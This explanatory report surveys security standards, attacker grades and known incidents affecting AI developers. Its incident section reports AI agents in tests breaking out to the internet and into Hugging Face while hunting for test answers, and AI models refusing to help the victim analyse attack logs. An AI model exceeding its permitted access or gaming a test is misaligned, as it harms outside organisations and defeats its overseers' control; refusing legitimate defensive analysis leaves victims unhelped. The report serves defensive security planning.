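# Cybersecurity standards for AI developers, their hardware suppliers and the firms that process their data

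## What needs protecting at an AI company, and what is a security standard?

A cybersecurity standard is a published set of requirements that a firm's safeguards can be checked against. Banks, hospitals and power companies have worked under such standards for years. Frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the most capable level of the day, are newer to them, as are many of the firms that supply their chips, run their data centres and label their data. All these firms hold things that criminals, competitors and foreign governments would like to copy, corrupt or switch off.

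Security engineers sort those harms under three headings. Confidentiality fails when someone reads or copies an asset without permission, integrity fails when someone alters it without permission, and availability fails when its owner cannot use it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from a non-profit group called the SL5 Task Force, sets all three as objectives for an AI developer's critical assets. It builds on a study by the US research organisation RAND, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which dealt only with theft. Much of the later work has kept that emphasis.

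### The assets

| Asset | If someone copies it | If someone alters it | If the owner cannot use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The thief runs the model with no oversight | The model carries hidden behaviour to every customer | The service stops; without a backup, training starts again |
| Algorithmic insights | A rival trains better models for less money | Sabotaged code or results mislead the researchers | Research stalls while the team rebuilds code and records |
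| Training data | A rival gains a costly collection; personal details in it may leak | Planted material changes how the trained model behaves | Training waits |
| User data | Customers' questions and files become known to outsiders | False records hide misuse or distort later training | The developer cannot serve or investigate accounts properly |
| Chips and their signing keys | A stolen key lets an attacker pass off malicious chip software as genuine | A tampered chip leaks data or miscalculates | Expensive computing time goes to waste |

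Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. They hold the results of nearly all the expensive work in one file that anyone with access can copy. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models, excluding the cost of data and research. A thief avoids these costs, but to use the file still needs the model's architecture (the structure the numbers fit into, which it may be possible to work out from the file) and enough computing power to run the model. RAND put the cost of that computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

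A thief who steals the weights also escapes the developer's safeguards. The developer can screen requests, watch for abuse and close accounts only on machines it controls, and it cannot recall a stolen copy. Anyone who has the weights can run the model elsewhere and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on examples they choose. This can remove the refusals that the developer trained in.

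This argument has two limits. First, guarding a copy of a model's weights is pointless once the developer has published them, as some do. Second, a stolen model loses value over time. Sytsma (2026) observes in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* that the cost of reproducing a frontier capability tends to fall as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. The thief therefore gets a head start, and how much that matters depends on what the model can do in the meantime.

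Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design know-how behind a model, held in code, documents and people's heads. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of language-model performance about every eight months. Unlike stolen weights, which give the thief one model, a stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards. But applying it takes chips, data and engineers, which many thieves lack.

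Weights and insights also leak differently. Frontier weights run to terabytes, and sending out a single terabyte at one megabyte per second would take more than eleven days, which gives a defender a chance to notice. An insight may take a minute to explain. Experts at a workshop run by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that even the attention mechanism, which is central to today's language models, could have leaked in casual conversation at a party.

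For training data, integrity is a greater worry than secrecy. Developers often scrape the data from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators, as RAND notes, so much of it was never secret. But an attacker can plant material in it to change how the trained model behaves, which is called data poisoning. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available defences are not enough against a sophisticated attacker. For user data, the main danger is a leak, because people type medical histories, contracts and unreleased code into chatbots.

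The chips need protecting because everything else on the list passes through them. A chip maker uses a secret key to sign the low-level software that runs on its chips, and each chip checks the signature before loading anything. Keys are also used for attestation, in which a chip provides cryptographic proof of what hardware and software is running. An attacker who stole such a key could undermine those checks for every customer who relies on that line of chips, even those whose own security was faultless.

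### One model, from data vendor to customer

Suppose a developer wants its next model to answer medical questions better. It hires a data vendor, which recruits doctors to write and grade sample answers. The vendor now holds part of the training data. It also holds the developer's instructions, which show what the developer is trying to improve and by what method, so some algorithmic insight has left the building before training begins. Firms of this kind are data processors in a broad sense: outside firms that collect, label, store or analyse data for an AI developer. (EU data-protection law uses the term more narrowly, for whoever handles personal data on another's behalf.)

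The developer's engineers combine the vendor's files with text from other sources, and its researchers write the training code. At this stage the insights are on laptops, in chat channels and in the researchers' memories.

Training takes place on a cluster of thousands of chips, often in a building that belongs to another company. The chip maker keeps the signing keys. The data-centre operator controls the doors, the power, much of the network and the staff with physical access to the machines. The model's weights are created on this cluster, and the training software saves them at intervals in case of a crash. The developer therefore soon owns many copies of an unfinished but valuable model, and often depends on another company to keep them physically secure.

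When the model is ready, the developer copies the weights to other data centres that answer customers' requests. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a design for these data centres that would protect the weights, the algorithms and the customers' data together. Customers send questions and receive answers but never hold the weights. Their questions become user data held by the developer, and perhaps by another data processor that stores or analyses the logs. The answers are also valuable, because with enough of them a customer can attempt distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs to copy its abilities without taking its weights.

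The three kinds of firm are developers, hardware and data-centre firms, and data processors. One company can be more than one of these. Google, for example, designs chips, runs data centres and trains models. Where the firms are separate, the developer influences the others' security mainly through contracts, and in particular through a flow-down term, which passes a customer's security duties on to its suppliers and their subcontractors. Thiergart and colleagues include such a term in their draft. Without it, a labelling firm could promise to handle data carefully and then send the work to a subcontractor that had made no such promise.

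### Controls, standards, audits and laws

A security control is one specific safeguard, such as a rule, enforced by the storage system, that two people must approve any export of model weights.

A security standard is a collection of such controls, worded so that different firms can apply them. NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls, includes dual authorisation and leaves each organisation to name the actions that need a second approver. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft as an overlay on this catalogue, which is a document that adds to or changes its controls for a particular use. They call for dual authorisation of critical operations involving "covered models", meaning models above capability thresholds that the developer sets itself. A firm that set the thresholds high could meet the requirement and still leave a fairly dangerous model under weaker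 rules.

An auditor wants evidence that the rule works in practice. For the weight file, they might ask for a list of every account that can read it, the export log with both approvers' names, and a live attempt to export the file with only one approval. These checks can reveal problems that don't appear in the written policy, such as an administrator's account that bypasses the rule or a forgotten copy on a test server. RAND lists faulty configuration and less secure copies among the ways attackers could reach model weights.

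When a body independent of the firm does this work, it is called a third-party audit. Auditors of AI companies do not yet share many standard procedures. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts what the field most needed, and protocols for auditing AI companies and systems ranked seventh in importance. The paper discloses, as a conflict of interest, that three of its authors work for Irregular, a company that sells such audits.

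Certification means that a recognised body declares, after an audit, that a firm meets a named standard, so that customers can rely on the result. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) studies seven US compliance regimes, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and outlines a possible industry-run scheme for AI. Under that scheme, a third party would audit the developer, a committee would review the result, and a public registry would list the certificate, which the scheme could later suspend or withdraw.

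A developer can decline to join such a scheme. A law binds every firm it covers and can add deadlines and penalties, but it often describes safeguards much more broadly than a standard does. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares state and international rules for frontier AI, some of them voluntary. The paper found that nearly all require measures such as protecting weights against unauthorised access. Many also require developers to report incidents, and New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline. A duty to prevent unauthorised access does not specify whether one approver is enough, so engineers still need a standard for that.

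People use the word "standard" loosely, so it helps to check what stage a document has reached. The SL5 text is version 0.1. NIST's SP 800-239, described in the law-firm alert *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), is an initial public draft that analyses threats to AI data centres and offers basic recommendations. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* proposes measures to use until an AI-specific data-centre standard exists.

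### Prescribing measures or prescribing outcomes

A prescriptive requirement specifies the measure a firm must take, such as "Two people must approve every export of weights." An outcome-based requirement, such as "A criminal gang must not be able to copy the weights," specifies the result and lets the firm choose how to achieve it.

An auditor can check the first requirement quickly, and two auditors will probably agree. But a firm can meet it fully and still lose the file through a backup that nobody thought to cover. The second requirement covers the backup too, and it does not go out of date when attackers change their methods. However, it is harder to audit, because nobody can observe that a theft is impossible. The auditor has to rely on judgement and on hired testers who try to break in. Mitch and colleagues recommend that a government-run regime combine both kinds of requirement with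 a third, risk-informed requirements, which tie the safeguards to an assessment of the risk in each case.

RAND's work combines outcomes with specific measures. It defines each level of protection by the attacker that the defences should stop, then lists the measures that experts think this would take. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues caution that their lists are not a complete standard and accept that a firm might reach the same goal by somewhat different means.

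### Grading the attacker

An outcome-based requirement means little unless it specifies which attackers it must stop, because almost any defence will stop some. RAND therefore sorted attacking operations into five grades of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduced unchanged in 2026. The figures are rough equivalents, and each budget is an upper limit for one operation.

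| Grade | People | Time | Budget | Starting position | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure or access | Hobbyists; untargeted attacks |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Own cyber infrastructure, no access | Professional hackers seizing an opportunity |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, no access | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies |
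| OC3 (insiders) | Far fewer resources and less expertise | – | – | Significant legitimate access | Disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100, across hacking, human intelligence and physical operations | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, state legal cover, interception of communications | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

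OC3 groups insider threats with criminal groups such as ransomware gangs, though the two have little in common. An insider threat is harm done by a person or system that already has legitimate access, such as a senior researcher with a grudge. RAND put them together because robust defence against either takes a comparable investment, although the measures only partly overlap. A firm that claims to stop OC3 should therefore be able to show that it has dealt with both.

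The budgets can also mislead, because a state that already owns hacking tools and listening posts can reuse them, so its next operation costs far less than it would cost a newcomer. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year. The head-counts are a measure of capability, so a small group could move up a grade without hiring anyone if AI tools take over part of the work, as Gekker and colleagues expect when they warn of attacks launched or scaled up with AI.

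RAND matches each grade of attacker, OC1 to OC5, with a security level, SL1 to SL5. The 32 experts it interviewed agreed much more closely about what OC1 to OC3 attackers can do than about OC4 and OC5, and the definitions reflect this. RAND says an SL3 system "can likely thwart" OC3 attackers, but only that one could plausibly claim an SL5 system would thwart most OC5 attackers.

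## What attacks have AI developers suffered so far?

Much less is publicly known about the attacks AI developers have suffered than about the possible attacks that RAND's grades describe. What is known depends on what companies, prosecutors and anonymous sources chose to reveal.

| Incident | Date | What the attacker got | How the public learned of it | Kind of control that was missing or failed |
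|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider in OpenAI's staff forum | Early 2023 | Details of model design | Press report, July 2024 | Protection for research discussions |
| Engineer at Google | Uploads from May 2022 to May 2023 | Designs and software for AI supercomputers | Indictment, March 2024 | Limits on uploads to personal accounts |
| Distillation of Claude and other US models | Since at least late 2024 | Answers to train rival models on | Developers' public statements since early 2025; US government advisory in September 2026 | Identity checks on customers; monitoring across accounts |
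| OpenAI's own agents | July 2026 | Access to Hugging Face and other outside systems | Hugging Face's notice, then OpenAI's admission | Isolation; response to earlier warnings |
| Anthropic's and Meta's models under test | Disclosed 30 July and 5 August 2026 | Access to outside organisations' systems | The developers' own statements | Correct set-up of the test environment |

### An outsider in the staff forum

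Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details of its model designs from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a syndicated New York Times story, relied on two anonymous sources who knew of the incident. They said the hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and houses its AI.

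OpenAI's executives told the staff and the board in April 2023 that a hacker had accessed internal details about the company's AI. They did not tell law enforcement, because they judged the breach limited in scope, according to Fox Business' *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach*. The public learned of it from the press more than a year later. GZERO Media's *Oh BTW, OpenAI got hacked and didn’t tell us* identifies the hacker as a private individual and says employees worried that a foreign adversary could do the same.

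One person working alone would normally fall under OC1 or OC2, the two lowest of RAND's grades. Keeping the forum separate from the model-building systems may have protected the weights, although the hacker may never have tried to cross from one to the other. It did not protect the algorithmic insights, which staff had discussed in the forum.

### The engineer at Google

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019, and his job gave him access to confidential information about the machines on which the company trains AI. Prosecutors said that he began copying this information to a personal account on Google's cloud service in May 2022 and continued for almost a year. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the files covered Google's AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, a custom networking component, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as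 one supercomputer. Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files and later more than 1,000.

That list contains no model weights, but Ding had taken the know-how for building the machines that produce them. In 2023 he founded a company in China called Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a company document that cites experience with Google's computing platform: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

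Google's controls evidently did not stop a long series of transfers from its network to a private account. Its door records were also unreliable. Prosecutors said an intern used Ding's badge to make it look as though he was at the office while he was in China promoting his company. A badge reader records only which badge opened a door, so a company has to check other evidence, such as where the employee logs in from, to know who used the badge.

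In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the judge threw out the espionage convictions in August because he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stood. Each carried up to ten years in prison, but on 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than twelve months. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has since imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

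The espionage verdict against a former Google engineer no longer stands, although accounts written before August, such as the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential information*, still report it. The case is now one of an employee who stole for his own business. That makes him an OC3 insider on RAND's scale, the kind of attacker that an SL3 developer should probably be able to stop.

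### Copying through the front door

The largest attacks on record, by volume, were distillation campaigns, which involved no break-in to the developer's systems. A copier opens accounts, asks the developer's model many questions and trains another model on the answers. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese AI companies of doing this to its Claude models. Later accusations involved much larger numbers. Lawfare describes a letter from Anthropic to US lawmakers about the Chinese technology company Alibaba. ThePrint and The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* give figures from Anthropic's September threat report.

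| Company accused by Anthropic | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported February 2026 | Over 150,000 | About 24,000 across all three companies reported in February |
| Moonshot AI | Reported February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | (as above) |
| MiniMax | Reported February 2026 | Over 13 million | (as above) |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | 28.8 million | Over 25,000 |
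| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the daily peak |
| Moonshot AI | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million | 5,380 |

The two Alibaba periods overlap, so adding the figures together could count some exchanges twice.

Encryption, two-person approval for exports and limits on outgoing data can protect the weight file, but they do not stop this kind of copying, which uses only the model's answers. The developer has to send those answers to customers because they are its product.

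Detection is hard for a similar reason. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which looks harmless by itself but becomes suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. The copiers therefore spread out their requests. One commercial proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

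Some of this traffic used real customers' names. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that proxy services use stolen payment cards and stolen API keys, the passwords that programs use to access a model. A customer who leaves a key exposed can therefore enable someone else's campaign.

User data also leaked from one AI developer to another. Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly passed its customers' questions to Claude and presented the answers as its own, nearly 300,000 times in ten days. This sent the customers' private material to Anthropic's servers without their knowledge. Anthropic accused DeepSeek of something similar, and says that the traffic relayed through DeepSeek exposed working login details for a Russian government database.

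It is unclear whether this counts as theft. Developers regularly use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic objects to the false identities, the breach of its terms of service and the evasion of its ban on commercial access from China. Copying a model this way also yields less than stealing its weights. The copier must still train its own model, which takes chips and engineers, and can reproduce only what the original's answers reveal. But it obtains, without permission, some of the abilities that the developer paid to create, and Anthropic thinks the resulting model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

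Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which made the accusations. The company supports export controls on chips and used the February post to argue for them, so it has a stake in how people interpret these events. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusations. Anthropic can directly observe accounts, payment methods and traffic, and it says some of the request data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It is much less able to judge how much the copied answers improved its rivals' models.

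Anthropic notes that OpenAI has drawn attention to such copying since early 2025. In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI backed the developers' claims in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They named six companies, said the Chinese government was probably aware, and called distillation the core of those companies' AI development. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train its R1 and V3 models, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 first appeared, so it cannot have been used to train the original R1.

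The agencies advise developers to look for unusual accounts and usage, share what they find with other providers, and subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation. Altering answers could harm honest customers. If a developer wrongly suspects a research group that sends many similar questions, the group will get worse answers and may never find out why.

### AI agents that got out of their tests

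In July 2026, several OpenAI models reached the internet during cybersecurity tests and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were working as agents, meaning that they ran programs and took other actions on their own, and OpenAI had reduced their usual safeguards for the tests. OpenAI says an internal research model was mainly responsible. The agents carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend, and Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

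The agents attacked Hugging Face while looking for the answers to the test they were taking, Fortune (2026) reported, citing Hugging Face's investigation. Nobody had told them to attack the company. The incident was an unusual insider threat because the insider was a system with legitimate access to the test machines and the victims were other companies.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI disclosed five days later that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. By then about ten days had passed since the attack. Hugging Face also had trouble investigating. James (2026), in *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind the hack*, reported that Anthropic's models refused to analyse the attack logs, so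 Hugging Face turned to a Chinese model, GLM 5.2. Such refusals are meant to keep AI from helping attackers.

Anthropic then disclosed its own incidents on 30 July, saying that its models had broken into three organisations during cybersecurity tests, and Meta reported a similar case on 5 August. Pardesi and Dey (2026), in *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, report that both stemmed from configuration errors that left the models connected to the open internet. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, had reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw.

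In Meta's case, an outside security firm, Irregular, made the error. Irregular called it the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had already disclosed, and said the model had not escaped from a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment). A developer that hires an outside tester needs to check the isolation of the tester's environment as carefully as it checks its own.

Isolation failed in different ways in these cases. At Anthropic and Meta, the barrier was missing. A check from inside the environment before the test should have revealed this. At OpenAI, the barrier existed, but the agents could reach and attack shared software that it depended on. Any system that a test environment shares with the rest of the company is therefore part of the barrier and needs the same protection.

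The evidence on credentials is thinner. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a personal blog post by Dubach, notes that OpenAI later reported limited use of four accounts on outside services. An agent with a working login looks like an ordinary user to the service it enters. Keeping live passwords and keys away from test machines and being able to cancel them quickly both reduce that risk.

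Monitoring had given OpenAI some warning. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents used a shared internal system to communicate with one another in May and compromised it in early July, causing an outage. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. Alerts are of little use unless someone has both the authority and the duty to stop the test.

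McKinney and Python (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argue in *EFF’s AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework* that long-established precautions would probably have prevented most of these breaches. They add that developers discovered most of the incidents long after they happened. The argument about precautions fits the configuration errors well. It fits OpenAI's case less well, because no company can install a fix for a flaw that nobody has reported, although acting on the events of May and early July might still have prevented the break-in.

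### No confirmed theft of model weights

None of these incidents is a confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights, and no such theft appears to have become public. This is reassuring only to the extent that a theft would have become public.

A developer might well not have noticed a theft, because copying a file leaves the original in place and the developer's service carries on as before. Section 1's calculation that a terabyte takes more than eleven days to send assumed a slow connection, which attackers do not always face. Anthropic's September report describes criminals who took more than a terabyte from a technology provider, and another breach in which attackers went from first access to bulk theft within hours. A developer that did discover a theft might also keep quiet, as OpenAI did about its forum.

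A lack of reported thefts is stronger evidence against theft by criminals than against theft by states. The criminals in Anthropic's report make money by threatening to publish what they have stolen, so their thefts tend to become known, whereas an intelligence service gains most if the victim never finds out. To illustrate with invented numbers, someone might start by thinking there is a 20% chance that a criminal gang has stolen a frontier model, and that such a theft would stay secret only one time in five. Hearing of no theft should reduce their estimate to about 5%. If they start at the same 20% for a state, but think that a state's theft would stay secret nine times in ten, hearing of no theft should reduce their estimate only to about 18%.

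The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" that applies to the theft of model weights. Evidence about AI risks emerges slowly, so governments may lock in measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait. Waiting may never produce enough evidence about weight theft, because the most skilled thieves are the least likely to leave any.

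If Anthropic's figures are right, the companies it accused of distilling Claude probably did not have Claude's weights. A company that already had them would have little reason to send Claude nearly three million requests a day through fake accounts. An intelligence service could still have stolen the weights and kept them to itself.

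## How far do general cybersecurity standards cover AI developers?

The best-known cybersecurity standards apply to any kind of company, and none of them singles out model weights. They still address many of the weaknesses in the incidents above, because other companies have the same weaknesses. A bank employee, for example, can also copy files to a private cloud account. But the standards let each firm largely decide what to protect and how strongly. Since 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and European standards bodies have been adding guidance specific to AI, most of which is still in draft.

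### What a certificate or an audit report proves

ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for information security management systems, the policies, roles and routines a firm uses to decide what to protect and to check that it is protected. The firm begins by choosing a scope, such as the whole company or one product. It assesses the risks within that scope, decides how to treat each one, and compares its choices with an annex of 93 reference controls. It writes a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it uses and its reasons for leaving out the rest. An outside certification body then reviews the paperwork, checks that staff follow it, and issues a certificate that usually lasts three years, with a shorter audit every year.

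The certificate is good evidence that the firm manages security methodically within the stated scope, but much weaker evidence that a given attacker would fail. A developer could certify the service its customers use and leave out the cluster where it trains its models. Even with the cluster in scope, the firm's own risk assessment largely determines how strong the safeguards are. An auditor can object when a firm has overlooked an obvious risk, but the standard sets no minimum strength for safeguards. A customer who cares about the security of model weights therefore needs to see the scope and the statement of applicability as well as the certificate.

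In a SOC 2 report, a company's managers describe its system and controls, and an independent accounting firm gives an opinion. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants publishes the criteria under five headings: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every report covers security, and the company chooses whether to add the others. In a Type 1 report, the accountants judge whether the description is fair and the controls are suitably designed on a single date. In a Type 2 report, they also judge whether the controls worked over a period, often six or twelve months, and list their tests and any failures.

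Suppose a developer states that its managers review every quarter who can read its weight files. The accountants take a sample of quarters and look for records of the reviews. If the reviews took place, the control has probably passed, even if the managers approved access for 40 people each time. The accountants could question whether approving that many people meets the criteria, but the criteria don't set a maximum.

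A developer that rents its cluster may leave the data-centre operator's controls out of its SOC 2 report, provided the report discloses this. The reader then needs the operator's own report to learn who can physically access the machines.

### NIST's outcomes and NIST's catalogue

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 (CSF) lists 106 desirable outcomes, called subcategories, under six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. One subcategory, PR.AA-05, is that a firm sets access permissions in a policy, enforces and reviews them, gives people only the access their jobs require (least privilege), and splits sensitive tasks so that no single person controls all of one (separation of duties).

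The NIST Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) is voluntary and lets each firm decide how to apply it. NIST issues no certificate for it, so a company that describes itself as "aligned with the CSF" is usually reporting its own assessment.

SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of controls, is far more detailed. Each control has a basic requirement, often with optional enhancements that make it stricter, and blanks for the organisation to fill in, such as how often to review accounts. No system needs the entire catalogue, so a companion document, SP 800-53B, uses it to define three baselines: low, moderate and high.

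An organisation finds its baseline by separately rating the harm that a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would do. Limited harm counts as low, serious harm as moderate, and severe or catastrophic harm as high. The highest of the three ratings sets the baseline, which the organisation then adjusts to its circumstances. US federal agencies have to follow this process. Private companies may choose to follow it, or may have to if they want certain government customers, since FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, builds on these baselines.

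Two firms that claim the same baseline started from the same list, so they are easier to compare than two firms with ISO certificates. The choice of list still depends on a judgement about harm. A developer that regards a stolen model as a commercial loss might rate the harm as moderate, while one that worries about what a thief could do with the model would rate it as high.

### The AI-specific layer

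*Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (SP 800-218A; Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) is the only one of NIST's AI-specific security texts discussed here that is finished. It adds AI to an existing NIST framework for writing software with fewer vulnerabilities, and is intended first for the companies that develop the models.

Booth and colleagues label each addition as a recommendation (something a firm should do), a consideration (something it should think about) or a note. The additions cover data collection and the design, training and evaluation of models, but not deployment or operation, so they stop at about the point where a developer starts copying weights to the data centres that serve customers. Booth and colleagues describe the text as a starting point and "not a checklist", and expect firms to drop the items that don't suit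 them, so an auditor could not fail a firm merely for omitting one. A customer could give the text more force through a contract that specifies which party performs each practice and how that party will prove it has done so.

NIST's second project applies the CSF to AI. The preliminary draft of *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) goes through all 106 CSF subcategories from three angles. "Secure" covers protecting an organisation's own AI systems, "Defend" covers using AI in cyber defence, and "Thwart" covers resisting attackers who use AI. The draft applies to firms that develop AI, but its examples under Secure are of AI used to forecast demand at restaurants, set insurance premiums and balance loads on power grids.

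The draft also gives each subcategory a priority from 1 to 3 under each angle. After NIST received more than 1,400 comments, its *Discussion Essay* (2026) proposed removing these ratings. NIST argues that priorities differ between sectors, could conflict with those in its other profiles, and would soon go out of date. This is reasonable for a document with such a broad readership, since a restaurant chain and a frontier developer should not work through the list in the same order. But without the ratings, the developer would get even less help deciding what to do first.

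NIST said it planned to release a fuller public draft in 2026. The project's web page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, lists the status as "Reviewing Comments". The new name follows an executive order of 29 September 2026 that directed US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". Earlier documents keep their old titles.

The third project, which NIST called COSAiS until October 2026 and now calls COSIS, is a set of overlays on SP 800-53. It could matter most to developers, because controls are more specific than outcomes. In January, NIST (2026) published an outline for an overview and four overlays. The first overlay is for organisations that use predictive AI and works through two cases, forecasting when machines will need maintenance and screening job applicants. The second is on generative AI, and the third is for AI developers.

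The outline assumes that the organisation has already put the moderate baseline in place, so the overlays are shorter and need only add what AI changes. The moderate baseline may be the wrong starting point for a frontier developer, because NIST's own rating method would call for the high baseline if the theft of a model could do severe or catastrophic harm. NIST has asked for comments on the assumption and intends to revisit it.

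The outline's changes are also small. An overlay can alter a control's requirement, suggest values for its blanks, or add to the explanatory discussion. For the 11 sample controls in its summary table, the outline adds discussion to all of them, suggests a value for one, and changes no requirements. NIST has said that organisations may use as many or as few of the suggestions as they like.

NIST first aimed to publish a draft overlay early in the 2026 financial year, which began in October 2025, but later postponed it to between April and June 2026. The project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still had only a concept paper and the January outline when NIST updated it on 20 October. NIST plans to finish the whole series in 2027 if resources allow.

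The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC published a draft standard, prEN 18282 (*Artificial intelligence*), for comment in May 2026. It supports the cybersecurity requirements in the EU's AI Act for high-risk systems, a legal category that includes AI for sorting job applicants. A general-purpose model is not high-risk merely because it is powerful, although the draft allows for use beyond high-risk systems. The draft covers data poisoning, the poisoning of pre-trained components, inputs designed to make a model err, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. For each, it sets out measures to prevent, detect and respond to the problem, and to limit and repair the damage. A provider that cannot reasonably use a given technique may substitute another if it justifies the choice in its documentation. Publication of the standard is expected in January 2027.

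ISO/IEC 42001 often appears alongside these texts, but security is only part of its subject. Like ISO/IEC 27001, it is a management-system standard, but it covers how an organisation governs its AI, including who is responsible, how effects on people are assessed, and how data quality is handled. A firm can be certified under it without showing that its model weights are hard to steal.

### An administrator who copies the weights

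A developer may want to stop a storage administrator from copying a frontier model's weights to her own machine, even though her account can read every file because she sometimes has to restore backups. This requirement shows how these documents differ in practice.

| Document | Closest provision | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Reference controls on privileged access, separation of duties, data leakage and logging | Whether the storage system is in scope, and how strict the controls are |
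| SOC 2 | Criteria on restricting access and the movement of information | Which controls the firm uses to meet them |
| CSF 2.0 | PR.AA-05: least privilege and separation of duties | The method |
| SP 800-53 | Least privilege, logging and encryption in the moderate baseline; two-person approval in the catalogue | Whether the firm adds two-person approval, which no baseline requires for access to files |
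| ISO/IEC 42001 | General duties to manage AI risks | Nearly all the security detail |
| SP 800-218A, by Booth and colleagues | Indirect access only to weights; approval by several people; isolated environments | Whether the firm adopts these measures; anything after development |
| Cyber AI Profile, by Megas and colleagues | PR.AA-05 again, with advice on permissions for AI systems | Limits on human administrators beyond ordinary practice |
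| Overlay outline, by NIST | Minimum access rights for users, services, models and pipelines; a control against sending data out | The developers' overlay, still to come |
| prEN 18282, by CEN-CENELEC | Measures against attacks on confidentiality | Conventional security of the computers and networks |

The measures in the moderate baseline would help, but an administrator trying to steal a file could get past each of them. Least privilege reduces the number of administrators, though somebody still needs enough access to restore the backups. Logging records the copying, but an investigator may not see the record until the file has gone. Encryption protects the data on a stolen disk, but it doesn't stop an administrator whose account can decrypt it.

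Requiring a second person to approve any export of model weights is a more direct safeguard against an administrator copying them alone. SP 800-53 includes this control as an optional enhancement, but none of the three baselines requires it. A developer could therefore meet even the high baseline and still let one administrator copy the weights without anyone else's approval.

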